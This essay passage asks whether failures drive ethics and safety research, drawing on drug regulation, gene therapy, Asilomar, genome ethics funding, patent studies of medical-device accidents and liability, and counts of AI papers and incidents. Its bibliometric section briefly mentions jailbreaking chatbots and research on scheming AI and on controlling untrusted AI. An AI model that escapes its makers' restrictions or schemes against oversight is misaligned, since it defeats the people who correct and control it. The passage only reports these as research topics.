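A government can also make research a condition of selling a product. From the late 1950s, companies sold thalidomide in 46 countries as a safe sedative, and doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. By the time most countries withdrew it, in 1961 and 1962, it had harmed about 10,000 children, many of whom were born with shortened or missing limbs, according to *Epidemiological Surveillance of Birth Defects Compatible with Thalidomide Embryopathy in Brazil*. The United States largely avoided this harm because the FDA had not approved the drug.

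US Senator Estes Kefauver began holding hearings on the drug industry in December 1958 and wanted to lower prices. His bill lacked enough support until the thalidomide disaster. Congress then passed a revised version in October 1962 with most of the price measures removed, as *Orphans in the Market* describes.

After a toxic medicine killed 105 people, companies had to show from 1938 onward that a new drug was safe. The 1962 amendments made them prove that it was effective too, which required rigorous and expensive trials. The amendments also required researchers, with some exceptions, to get consent from the people they tested new drugs on.

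The new requirement did not match the disaster very well, because thalidomide was good at relieving nausea and a company could have proved that it worked. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* adds that the drug does not cause birth defects in rats and mice, the usual laboratory animals, and calls the amendments "crisis-driven regulatory panic". The point about animals is good, but "panic" seems unfair to a bill that followed almost four years of hearings.

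The law produced more research than any scandal or ethics code had. A company could not sell a drug without a trial, so it no longer decided whether to run one by guessing how likely a harm was and how much of it the courts would make the company pay for. But because trials were expensive, companies had less reason to develop drugs with few buyers, which people began to call "orphans" in the years after the amendments.

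### A death in a field with oversight

By 1999, gene therapy had more oversight than almost any other kind of medicine. An NIH committee had been reviewing proposals to put foreign genes into patients since the 1980s. *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies*, a researcher's memoir, describes the first such trial. The committee split over it in October 1988, and the NIH director asked for unanimity. In December the committee voted 13 to 0 in favour, with one abstention. The activist Jeremy Rifkin then sued, and the researchers could not treat their first patient until May 1989.

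Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare liver disorder, volunteered for an experimental gene therapy in Philadelphia in the hope of helping others. His medication was controlling the disorder well. He received the therapy on 13 September 1999 and died four days later from a severe immune reaction. According to *Is Malaysia Ready for Human Gene Editing*, the researchers had not told him that monkeys had died after similar injections. His family's lawsuit alleged that the university and some of its doctors had undisclosed financial interests in the treatment.

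If failures drive ethics research, this death should have led to a lot of it, but its main lessons were not new. Everyone already agreed that volunteers should be told about the monkey deaths, so the obvious remedy was to enforce the existing rules. How to manage conflicts of interest was less settled. *Bioethics of somatic gene therapy*, a literature review, cites 17 articles on the difficulty of doing so, though the amount of private money in gene therapy may have prompted them as much as this one death did.

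The lawsuit might have established when a researcher who hides a financial interest is liable for harm to a volunteer. *Legal liabilities in research* explains that the parties settled before trial, so the court never ruled on the question. Liability can make one institution pay without giving others a clear rule to follow.

### Asilomar and the fear of regulation

The best-known example of anticipatory ethics, ethical work begun before any harm has occurred, comes from molecular biology. In the early 1970s, molecular biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. Nobody had been hurt, but some of them worried that bacteria altered this way might escape and make people ill. In 1974, leading researchers published a letter announcing a voluntary pause in some experiments.

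In February 1975, scientists, lawyers and journalists met at Asilomar in California to discuss how recombinant DNA research could resume. NIH issued guidelines based largely on these discussions in June 1976. The guidelines ranked experiments by risk and set precautions for each rank, from simple laboratory rules to sealed facilities and strains of bacteria that were unlikely to spread to humans.

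Fear of regulation was one motive for the pause. Paul Berg, who led the call for it, later wrote that the scientists had feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions" on their field (quoted in *Trust in Science*). The strategy worked, in that Congress never regulated the technique. On this evidence, Asilomar refutes the claim that researchers wait for an injury before acting, but is consistent with their waiting for either an injury or a credible threat of regulation.

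However, the scientists had partly created the threat of regulation themselves. Few people outside biology knew about the technique until the researchers announced their worries. If they had wanted only to avoid regulation, they could have kept quiet in 1973 and 1974. They probably spoke up because they were concerned about the hazard, and they were so keen to write the rules themselves partly because they feared outside control.

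The scientists could not keep decisions about recombinant DNA research to themselves. In the summer of 1976, Alfred Vellucci, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, learned from a local newspaper that Harvard was planning a recombinant DNA laboratory in the crowded city. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts how the city council halted such experiments for three months and appointed a citizens' board. The board recommended stricter precautions than the NIH's but set aside the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering as outside its task. The Asilomar meeting also dealt mostly with how to do the research safely, so it led to more work on biological safety than on ethics.

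### A fixed share for genome ethics

The Human Genome Project, which mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003, paid for ethics research from the start. In October 1988 its first director at NIH, James Watson, announced at a press conference, apparently without warning, that part of the budget would go to studying the project's effects on society.

NIH first set aside 3% of its genome project budget for ethics research, and raised this to 5% in 1991. The Department of Energy, which also funded the project, set aside 3% after Senator Al Gore criticized it for having no such plan. In 1993 Congress made 5% the legal minimum for the NIH programme. *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (Dolan, Lee and Cho, 2022) reports that the programme's funding grew from $1.57 million in 1990 to about $22 million in 2020. The 2020 figure is about 15 times the average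 annual payment from the US Navy's 2014 grant for machine ethics.

The money quickly created a field. Dolan and colleagues report that there was virtually no earlier literature on how to think about the social effects of a new technology. By September 1991, NIH had funded 25 research grants and ten conferences. Scholars have since produced thousands of articles and books on subjects such as privacy, insurance and consent. In 2020 the programme also spent about $4 million on training new researchers.

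The programme's effect on policy is harder to judge. In 1992 a congressional committee recommended a separate advisory commission, because the programme was designed mainly to support academic research. The programme's working group did draft policy, but its chair, Lori Andrews, resigned in 1996, complaining of interference by the project's leaders. The other members resigned after an official evaluation proposed restructuring the group. According to *Rethinking Geoengineering Governance Utilizing the Playing God Argument*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that the programme did too little to steer the genetic research itself and could not be independent while it was part of the project.

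Andrews also reported hearing Watson say that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". She had fallen out with the project, so her account may not be entirely fair. But *Grand Challenges in Global Health* quotes Watson making a similar point about the programme: "It kept us from being attacked".

Dolan and colleagues credit the research with contributing to several policies, including a 2008 law against genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers. But Dolan works at a centre that the programme funds, and the law, which came 18 years after the programme began, had many other supporters. The case probably shows that setting aside a fixed share of a budget reliably produces research, but that its effect on policy is slow and uncertain.

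The programme is good evidence that ethics research can begin without a new failure, though older failures influenced it. The project's planners knew that ideas about heredity had inspired forced sterilization in America and mass murder in Germany, and the protections that followed Tuskegee were already in place. The research on genetic discrimination by insurers more clearly anticipated a problem, since it began before genetic tests were widely used.

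### Victims, money and fear of outsiders

Ethics work could begin without visible victims, and visible victims alone did not change ordinary practice. They seem to have had more influence on who had control. After Tuskegee and thalidomide, Congress passed laws that bound researchers and companies. Asilomar and the genome project involved no visible victims, and scientists kept most of the control. Biomedical researchers made up most of the committee that wrote the recombinant DNA guidelines, and the genome project's leaders decided how independent their ethics advisers could be.

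The more successful rules were all backed by someone who could withhold money or permission. In 1980 Martin Cline, a researcher in Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad after his review board had rejected the plan. He lost all his federal research funding, according to *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*. Researchers who breached the Nuremberg Code in the 1950s faced no such penalty.

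These famous cases cannot show how often powerful funders did nothing, but NIH was one such funder for years. Before 1966, it funded university research on patients without using its power to require review. It began requiring review because its officials had come to fear lawsuits, scandal and trouble with Congress, which controlled their budget. Funders of AI research have the same power, and some now require ethics review of proposals.

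This power does not extend to companies that spend their own money. NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines did not bind biotechnology firms without federal grants, and commercial work soon made up at least 95% of the technique's use. Towns around Boston adopted their own rules to cover these firms, and 90 had done so by 2024. Scheffler found that firms came to prefer places with rules, because investors there did not have to worry that an alarmed city council would shut a laboratory down. Clear rules might attract AI companies for the same reason. But the closest model for making them do research is the 1962 drug law, which required companies to produce the evidence before they could sell a product.

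## Statistical studies of accidents, liability and invention

Economists have tested whether accidents and lawsuits change what companies invent, mostly by counting patents. The better studies compare technologies affected by an accident with similar ones that were not, a comparison the historical cases lack. None of the studies is about machine ethics, and most are about medical devices, because American regulators keep detailed records of new products, injuries and recalls.

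### The overdoses in Los Angeles

On 8 October 2009, the FDA warned hospitals that Cedars-Sinai Medical Center in Los Angeles had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT brain scans. A CT scanner combines X-rays from many angles into a detailed picture of the inside of the body. The hospital had changed the scanner's settings a year earlier to show blood flow more clearly.

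Over the next two years, the New York Times published more than 20 articles on the dangers of medical radiation. The FDA eventually learned of about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals. It concluded that the scanners' makers, GE and Toshiba, had broken no rules, because the machines would not have caused overdoses if hospitals had followed the instructions. Congress held a hearing on a bill that would have required operators of such machines to be certified, but never passed it.

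In *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, Galasso and Luo (2019) used this scare to test whether an accident changes the direction of invention. Risk-mitigating technologies are inventions, such as airbags, that make harm from a product less likely or less severe. The scare is a good test because it was sudden and no new law or discovery about radiation came with it.

### Comparing two changes

If companies filed more safety patents after 2009, the accident might not be the reason, since they might have been filing more patents of every kind. Galasso and Luo dealt with this by using difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the affected group. Here is an example with invented numbers of patents per year:

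| Type of patent | Before the accident | After the accident | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner safety | 2 | 5 | +3 |
| Other scanner features | 10 | 11 | +1 |

Without the accident, safety patents would presumably have risen by 1 as well, from 2 to 3. They rose to 5, so the estimated effect of the accident is 2 extra patents a year, an increase of two-thirds over the expected 3. This estimate is right only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which nobody can check directly.

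The American patent office has 140 narrow classes for radiation diagnosis devices. Galasso and Luo judged that eight of these were about safety, such as shielding or control of the dose, and used the other 132 for comparison. They counted patents applied for between 2005 and 2015. From 2010 onward, each safety class gained an average of 1.78 patents a year more than the comparison classes did. The expected number was 1.63 per safety class, so safety patents increased by about 110%, though this was only about 14 extra patents a year across all eight classes.

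Several checks make the result more credible. Before the accident, the gap between the two groups did not differ significantly from year to year, so safety patents were not already increasing relative to the other group. With only eight safety classes, the test could have missed a modest trend, but the gap widened steadily after 2010. Galasso and Luo also identified safety patents by words in their titles instead of by class, and got similar results.

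A bigger problem is that scanner companies may have moved engineers from image quality to safety, which would reduce the comparison group's patents and exaggerate the effect. Galasso and Luo therefore also compared safety patents with patents for ultrasound and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which don't use this kind of radiation, and with patents for medical implants. The estimated increase fell to between 56% and 87%. It fell to 36% when they also left out every firm with patents in both groups, though this removed more than half of the safety patents. The accident probably increased safety invention, but the headline figure of 110% may be too high.

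New products followed a similar pattern. Companies must notify the FDA before they sell a new scanner, and notifications for radiation devices rose by about 30% relative to other medical devices. Almost all the increase came from products whose summaries included the word "dose". Some companies may have started to advertise safety features they already had, so this is weaker evidence of invention than the patents.

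### What hospitals wanted

The accident seems to have influenced the companies through their customers. In a 2002 survey, 3% of patients believed that a CT scan could raise their lifetime risk of cancer, compared with 25% in a 2010 survey.

After 2010, older Americans insured by Medicare had about 20% fewer high-radiation scans than expected from the trend in other scans. But hospitals and clinics became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade CT scanners, relative to chest X-ray machines. Both changes were larger in California and Alabama, the states with the six hospitals the FDA investigated. It is hard to think of another explanation for both changes. If doctors had lost interest in CT, hospitals would not have hurried to buy new scanners. Lower prices could explain the purchases but not the drop in use, and the one price estimate Galasso and Luo found showed an increase.

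The companies responded with two kinds of invention. The first was quick fixes, such as a dose display, an alert when the dose passed a limit, and better instructions for risky procedures. The head of Cedars-Sinai had asked for several of these features right after the accident. The FDA recommended similar ones, and the industry's trade association wrote them into its standards.

The second was iterative reconstruction, a different way of turning X-ray data into a picture. The usual method needed a lot of radiation to produce a clear picture. Iterative reconstruction starts with a guess at the picture and improves it step by step, which can cut the dose by up to 90%. Engineers had known about it since the 1970s but shelved it because a single slice took about 45 minutes to compute, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method. Even after computers got faster, the new pictures looked artificially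 smooth, and by one estimate radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to them.

Regulation can explain the quick fixes, but Galasso and Luo argue that it cannot explain iterative reconstruction, which went far beyond what the FDA had asked for. Manufacturers' liability does not explain it well either. According to Brookings' *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, the courts cleared the manufacturers because the hospitals had set the machines incorrectly. But hospitals could still be sued, and a hospital that fears lawsuits will pay more for a safer scanner. The study therefore cannot separate concern for patients from fear of lawsuits.

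GE and Siemens had iterative reconstruction in their products by 2010, within about a year of the accident, which is hardly enough time to develop it from nothing. One industry insider told Galasso and Luo that manufacturers had been working on lowering radiation doses all along, but that doctors had mainly wanted to "see more stuff". This fits Kingdon's idea that a crisis creates an opportunity to adopt existing solutions. The later rise in patents suggests that new work followed too.

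### When a scare reduces invention

Galasso and Luo also built a mathematical model of the choice between safety and other qualities. In the model, a hospital values a scanner at

quality − risk × H

where quality covers things like speed and sharp pictures, risk runs from 0 to 1, and H is the cost the hospital expects from harm, including malpractice claims. A scare raises H.

Suppose the existing scanner has quality 0.5 and risk 0.6, and a company has an idea for one with quality 0.4 and risk 0.2. If H is 0.2, the existing scanner is worth 0.38 to the hospital and the new one only 0.36, so the company drops the idea. If a scare raises H to 0.4, their values fall to 0.26 and 0.32. The hospital would now pay up to 0.06 for the safer scanner, and the research may be worth doing.

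The same scare can end other projects. A scanner with a quality of 0.6 and a risk of 0.9 would be worth 0.42 before the scare, more than the existing model, but only 0.24 after it.

Invention therefore shifts toward safer products, while the total amount may rise or fall. In the model, the total rises if the existing product is in the more dangerous half of the possible range, because inventors then have much room to improve on it. If the product is already about as safe as science allows, the scare mostly stops riskier projects. The halfway threshold depends on the assumption that every combination of quality and risk is equally likely, so only the general pattern should carry over to real products.

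Scanner companies already had a promising method available. A company whose robot made a terrible decision would have no such method if Drew McDermott was right that automating ethical behaviour requires solving all of AI. It might then cancel its more ambitious robots without funding any research in ethics.

### Liability can push either way

Many American business leaders and lawyers say that liability discourages invention, but the evidence is mixed.

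Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, found that liability costs at their average level raised manufacturing firms' ratio of research spending to sales by 15%. At very high levels, the effect was negative. But they compared different firms in the 1980s rather than following firms through a change in the law. Firms that develop novel products might have both bigger research budgets and higher insurance bills, even if neither causes the other.

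Changes in state law provide a better comparison. Some American states cap the damages that injured people can receive for pain and suffering, which reduces what doctors stand to lose in a malpractice case. Galasso and Luo (2016), in *Tort Reform and Innovation*, found that patents for medical instruments fell by about 14% in states with caps, the opposite of what we would expect if liability stifled invention. They argue that doctors buy some devices partly to avoid being sued, and have less reason to do so when lawsuits cost less. The effect was strongest in fields with many malpractice claims, such as surgery and orthopaedics, and too small to detect in dentistry. The caps also had no clear effect on the patents that later inventors cited most, so they may not have reduced the number of important inventions.

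Medical implants are the main example of liability doing damage. In 1990 Vitek, the leading maker of artificial jaw joints, went bankrupt after its implants failed. DuPont, which had only supplied the plastic but had much more money, then faced more than 600 lawsuits in 44 states. Silicone suppliers faced similar lawsuits over breast implants. DuPont stopped selling materials for any permanent implants, and other big suppliers also left the market. In an industry survey, about 60% of suppliers of such plastics said they were unwilling to sell to implant makers, mainly for fear of lawsuits.

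Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices. They excluded jaw and breast implants, which had failed, to measure the effect on products that had not. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others after 1990. Foreign implant makers, who could more easily buy plastics elsewhere, were affected less than American ones. The plastics suppliers' own patents did not decline, presumably because implants were a tiny part of their business.

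In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they had no part in designing or making the implant, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later. Galasso and Luo suggest that AI and robotics could have the same problem, since many of the firms are small enough to go bankrupt and the risks are hard to predict. A company that supplies an AI model to dozens of small robot makers would be in much the same position as DuPont. It might fund research to make the model behave better, or it might just forbid customers to use it in care homes.

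### What happens during a lawsuit

The threat of liability and an actual lawsuit may have different effects. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) tracks 45 leading medical device companies from 1995 to 2020. While a company faced mass lawsuits over a type of device, typically for about seven years, it was about 40% less likely to introduce a new device of that type in a given year. The drop was about half as large for rivals that sold the same type of device. Introductions of other types of device did not fall, and new product introductions returned to normal by around the second year after the lawsuits ended.

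One reason for the delay is that victims' lawyers can cite a better design as evidence that the original was defective. A company might therefore delay selling a safer product that is ready.

But research carried on, and during the lawsuits companies became more likely to apply for patents that mentioned safety or problems such as errors and failures. These patents also made up a larger share of their total. Both measures returned to normal once the lawsuits were over. This is some of the most direct evidence that legal pressure increases safety research, and that the increase lasts only as long as the pressure. It fits the account of a firm that weighs its own losses better than it fits Downs's cycle, in which activity stays above its old level.

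The study also suggests that harm has to be public to create this pressure. From 1999 to 2019, the FDA let makers of about 100 types of device report many problems in summaries that it did not publish. There were eventually 5.8 million hidden reports, compared with 8.2 million in the public database. Lawsuits were more likely when public reports increased, but additional hidden reports made no difference. This comparison may exaggerate the importance of publicity, because companies were not supposed to put deaths in the hidden system, and milder problems attract fewer lawsuits anyway. Still, lawyers search the public database for cases, and they cannot sue over a pattern of failures they don't know about.

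### Recalls and rivals

Studies of product recalls differ on who responds to a failure. *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response* (Ball, Macher and Stern, 2019) measured the time between a company's new medical devices from 2003 to 2015. After a company recalled a device, it took longer to submit its next one, while its competitors submitted theirs sooner. This is probably because a recall keeps the company's engineers busy and gives competitors a chance to take its customers.

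The size of the delay is uncertain. Ball and colleagues estimated that one recall delayed a company's next minor product of the same type by about 197 days. In a later version of the study, *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, the delay after a single recall is at most 43 days.

*Find and Replace* (Krieger, Li and Thakor, 2022) examines how drug companies responded after the FDA issued public warnings about approved drugs. The affected companies spent more on research and development, though mostly by buying other firms' projects rather than starting their own. Competitors shifted their money away from the kind of treatment involved.

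Competitors may draw different conclusions from a failure in the two industries. A faulty heart device can be one company's manufacturing mistake, whereas a dangerous drug may mean that similar drugs are dangerous too. If this is right, an AI failure should attract competitors when it looks like one developer's carelessness and deter them when it looks like a problem with the whole technology. A researcher who studies only the company that failed could then miss most of the response, or find a response that is offset by opposite responses from its rivals.

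Neither study counts safety inventions separately. A company that quickly releases a new device after a competitor's recall may be offering a safer product, or just a similar one timed to take advantage of the recall. The larger number of new products is therefore not evidence of more safety research.

### Disasters with nobody to sue

Natural disasters help separate the effect of harm from the effect of liability, because nobody is liable for an earthquake. *Necessity as the mother of invention* (Miao and Popp, 2014) compares countries' patents with their history of floods, droughts and earthquakes. It finds that disasters led to more inventions for reducing the damage from the same kind of disaster, though the size of the effect varied. Inventors responded to droughts and earthquakes in their own country but not to those abroad.

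The damage from a disaster would be a misleading measure here, because countries with good earthquake technology lose fewer buildings. Invention affects damage as well as being affected by it. Miao and Popp therefore used physical measurements of each event's severity, which inventions cannot change.

Hu, Lei and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion in *Disaster-mitigating and general innovative responses to climate disasters*, a study of Chinese provinces. They found that climate disasters between 2005 and 2013 led to more patents for technology that reduces the damage such disasters cause.

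These inventions could still be a response to money, since people who have just lived through a flood will pay more for flood defences. Personal experience seems to matter as well. Keding and Ritterrath (2025), in *Inventors' Personal Experience of Natural Disasters and Green Innovation*, matched French and German inventors to disaster records. Inventors affected by a disaster went on to produce 8.2% more green patents, while their other patents did not change. Most of the additional inventions reduced emissions, which would do almost nothing to protect the inventor's own house from the next flood. This suggests that harm can change what researchers care about, independently of what anyone will pay them to do. An AI researcher whose relative suffered from a machine's bad decision might respond in the same way, but few researchers would have that experience unless the harm was widespread.

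### Rules that create spending and rules that create customers

The evidence suggests that regulation's effect on invention depends on what a rule makes people do. In their implant study, Galasso and Luo describe a 1997 finding by Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer that environmental standards increased firms' research spending but did not necessarily increase their successful patent applications. Some of the money may have gone into adapting known methods to satisfy the rules. A law on ethical robots could lead to similar spending, and a study that measured only budgets would then overstate how much invention the law had produced.

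Amy Finkelstein studied three policies that aimed to get more people to use existing vaccines. None of them required companies to do research, yet clinical trials of new vaccines increased 2.5-fold. The introduction of Medicare, by contrast, does not seem to have led older people to take more drugs, and researchers found no increase in new drugs for the diseases of old age. Companies apparently did more research when a policy brought them customers. If so, a government that wanted machine ethics research might do better to buy care robots that meet a high ethical standard than to fine the makers of bad ones.

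Regulation can also weaken liability. In 2008 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* that patients could not use state law to challenge the design of a device that had passed the FDA's strictest review. Galasso and Luo found that mass lawsuits against such devices then became less common relative to those against other high-risk devices. A company with an expensive approval may therefore face less liability, so adding a regulation to a liability law does not always increase the total pressure on companies.

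### From scanners to ethical machines

Most research in machine ethics would not appear in patent counts. A philosopher who works out when a care robot should override a patient publishes an article, and nobody can patent a moral principle. Software companies may publish their methods or keep them secret instead of patenting them. If patents stayed flat after an AI failure, ethics research might still have grown.

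An increase in patents could mislead too, because inventions that reduce risk need not involve ethics. A dose alert warns a person, and iterative reconstruction produces an image with less radiation, but neither requires the machine to make an ethical decision. The scanner accident did raise the ethical question of how much image quality doctors should give up to reduce a patient's exposure to radiation. Radiologists answered it themselves by asking for "good enough" images instead of the best possible ones. An explicit ethical agent would have weighed image quality against radiation for each patient, but Galasso and Luo describe no invention of that kind.

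Hospitals could also compare scanners by their dose. A robot's moral judgment has no such score, so a robot company would find it harder to charge more for better ethics. The comparison with AI is closer on market structure, because five big companies dominated the scanner market. The largest were the fastest to adopt iterative reconstruction, perhaps because they could spread the cost over more sales. Large AI developers have the same advantage over small robotics firms.

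*Managing Medical Device Liability through Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2023) sorts safety inventions by whether customers will pay more for them and whether they protect the company in court. Childproof medicine bottles protect the company, though many adults find them annoying. Surgical robots appeal to hospitals, but one manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, faced 253 federal product liability cases between 2009 and 2022. One difficulty is that courts have no long-established safety standards for such new technology.

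A robot that reasons about ethics would probably be more like the surgical robot. Families might pay extra for one that could judge when to stop reminding their grandmother to take her pills. But if she became ill after the robot accepted her refusal, the company could have to defend that decision in court. A simpler robot that calls a nurse after every refusal would be easier to defend and would require no machine ethics research.

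## Counts of AI papers and AI incidents

Patents leave out most machine ethics research, so conference papers are a better measure, because AI researchers publish much of their work at conferences. If harm drives research, the number of papers about the dangers of AI should rise as AI does more harm. Papers and reported harms have both multiplied since 2020, but the kinds of papers that increased fastest seldom mention harm to anyone.

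### A count of 69,290 papers

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, November 2026) classified 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Four of the conferences cover AI and machine learning in general, three cover language processing, and three cover the ethics and social effects of AI.

A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI ethics, AI safety, reliability and explainability, and everything else. Silva counted research on harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy as ethics, and research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems as safety. A second version of the model then rechecked the 8,374 papers in the first two classes and removed those in which ethics or safety was only a minor topic, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers.

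Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), the year they overtook ethics papers. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213, but their share stayed between 5% and 7% because the conferences were growing too.

The labels seem fairly reliable. Silva had a different company's language model classify a sample, and its labels matched the first model's 98% of the time on whether a paper belonged under ethics or safety, and 85% of the time on whether the concern was central to the paper. A human then judged 131 disagreements and sided with the original labels in 96. This check cannot catch papers that both models mislabeled.

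The definition of safety matters more than these errors. Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller had earlier classified many of the same papers using a broader definition. Of the 1,882 matched papers they classified as safety, Silva's method classified only 27% the same way. Under Silva's rules, protecting a model against deliberately misleading inputs counts as reliability research if the model only classifies images, but as safety research if it is a chatbot. Some of the growth in safety research may therefore come from researchers doing similar work on newer models.

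The count also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports. It therefore misses a lot of research by AI developers, who have the most to lose from a failure.

### Safety papers that mention no victims

Only 11% of the safety papers mention harm that AI does to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. This doesn't fit well with the simple explanation that harm drives research. Ethics researchers study harms that are already happening, so their share of papers should have grown as reports of harm increased. Instead, the share of safety papers grew 13-fold. The proportion of safety papers that mention such harm barely changed, from 10.6% in 2020–2022 to 11.3% in 2023–2025.

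How the papers were coded explains part of the gap. General references to "harmful content" or catastrophic risk did not count as harm to people, so a paper on stopping chatbots from helping terrorists might not have qualified. A failure also need not hurt anybody. For example, someone can jailbreak a chatbot, which means talking it out of restrictions its makers set, without causing harm.

Judging by the topics of safety papers, researchers seem to have responded to failures of this kind. In 2020 more than half of the papers were about understanding how models work. By 2025 about 60% were about attacking, defending, restricting or testing them. Silva links this shift to the spread of chatbots. The shift would fit a harm-driven account in which a failure can attract researchers even if it has no victim, but the researchers may simply have been studying the newest models.

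Fear of catastrophe explains the choice of topics poorly. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about scheming AI, dangerous capabilities, biological risks or ways to control AI that people cannot trust. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was the largest topic, with 35% of the papers. Some researchers study it because they fear catastrophe, but it also offers problems on which they can measure progress. About 94% of safety papers use automated measurements. This fits Kuhn's point that researchers choose problems they expect to solve.

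### How people count AI incidents

The best-known count of AI failures comes from the AI Incident Database. The Partnership on AI, which technology companies fund and run jointly with non-profits, launched it in 2020. McGregor (2020) explains in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* that the database is modeled on aviation, where investigators record accidents so that others can avoid repeating them.

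Anyone can submit a link to a news story or academic article about an AI failure. Editors decide whether AI was sufficiently involved and group reports of the same event into one incident. The total does not measure how much harm AI has done, because every incident counts equally, however severe. The two crashes of Boeing 737 MAX 8 airliners, which killed 346 people, count as one incident, and so does a social network's translation of "good morning" as "attack them", which led to the user's arrest.

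Stanford University's annual AI Index publishes yearly totals of AI incidents, often quoted as 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025 (e.g. Williams and Scurrell, 2026, *The Watchtower Imperative*). But Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) originally put the 2023 total at 123. A year later, Reuel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, reported 233 incidents in 2024, an increase of 56.4%, which implies 149 for 2023. The database's editors keep adding incidents from past years. Comparing 233 with the original 123 would give an increase of 89%.

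The figure of 362 comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and it too may rise. The report also describes a separate count, for which the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, uses software to search news in many languages. The OECD recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025.

Counts of particular kinds of harm depend even more on the choice of source. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children for *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*. The OECD's monitor supplied 1,143 of them and the AI Incident Database only 47.

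Both sources depend on someone making a failure public. Williams and Scurrell consider the totals severe underestimates, partly because companies have commercial reasons not to disclose failures. Reuel thinks the increase in 2024 probably reflects both wider use of AI and greater public awareness. A survey of businesses shows a less dramatic change than the database. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% said they had experienced an AI incident, but among those businesses the proportion with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%.

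### Why two rising lines prove little

Incidents and safety papers have risen together:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the AI Incident Database | 149 | 233 | 362 |
| Safety papers at the ten conferences | 160 | 580 | 1,282 |
| All papers at the ten conferences | 10,736 | 14,513 | 20,160 |

The correlation between incidents and safety papers over these three years is above 0.999, where 1 is a perfect match. The correlation between incidents and all AI papers is also above 0.999, though most of those papers have nothing to do with safety or ethics. With only three years of data, almost any two quantities that grow steadily will correlate closely, so this is weak evidence that incidents drive safety research.

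More capable models could explain both increases. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 exposed millions of people to a chatbot's failures and gave researchers a new kind of system to study. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 safety papers and found that the number of such papers had grown since 2016. They assumed the spread of deep learning was partly responsible, but did not test this.

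Funding may also drive research. Silva attributes the rise of AI safety to political and financial influence. Donors who fear a future catastrophe may pay for research even when no new failure has occurred, as the Future of Life Institute's donors did in 2015. None of these studies compares paper counts with grants, so the size of this effect is unknown.

AI research as a whole has also grown. Stanford HAI's keyword count of papers on privacy, fairness, explainability and safety at six conferences rose from 329 in 2019 to 1,521 in 2025. But their share of papers at the general AI conferences stayed at around 8%, so most of the increase there came from the conferences getting bigger. In Silva's count, ethics and safety papers together grew from about 5% to 12% of the total. The two counts cover different conferences and topics, and a keyword search may miss newer terms. Whether AI researchers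 have shifted their priorities toward these subjects therefore depends on which count is right.

General growth cannot explain why safety's share rose so much in Silva's count. Regulation might be part of the reason. Governments held the first international AI safety summit in November 2023, and the number of safety papers more than tripled the following year. But many of the 2024 papers must have been under way before the summit, because conferences take months to review submissions.

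Research can also increase the number of recorded incidents, because more researchers looking for failures will probably find more of them. The database accepts academic articles as reports, and McGregor suggested that researchers cite incidents to show why their work matters.

### COMPAS and Gender Shades

Research on fairness in AI grew rapidly in the late 2010s, and this growth is often attributed to two exposures of bias. The first concerned COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. In May 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of its scores in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white ones.

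The program's maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Later that year, researchers proved that both sides could be right. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B will reoffend. In each group, a program flags 60% of the future reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
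| People who will reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the program flags | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged people who will not reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but the program is four times as likely to flag a harmless person in group A. When the groups reoffend at different rates, no program can equalize all these rates, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

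The scandal gave academics an exact mathematical problem, and ProPublica published its data, which many researchers then used to test their methods. A desire for recognition and concern about harm would therefore explain the growth of fairness research equally well. Computer scientists were already working on fairness before the scandal. They had proposed a mathematical definition of it by 2012 and held their first workshop on fairness in machine learning in 2014.

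The second exposure was *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 35% of the time, but about lighter-skinned men less than 1% of the time. They presented the study at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency, so the research community was already large enough to hold a conference.

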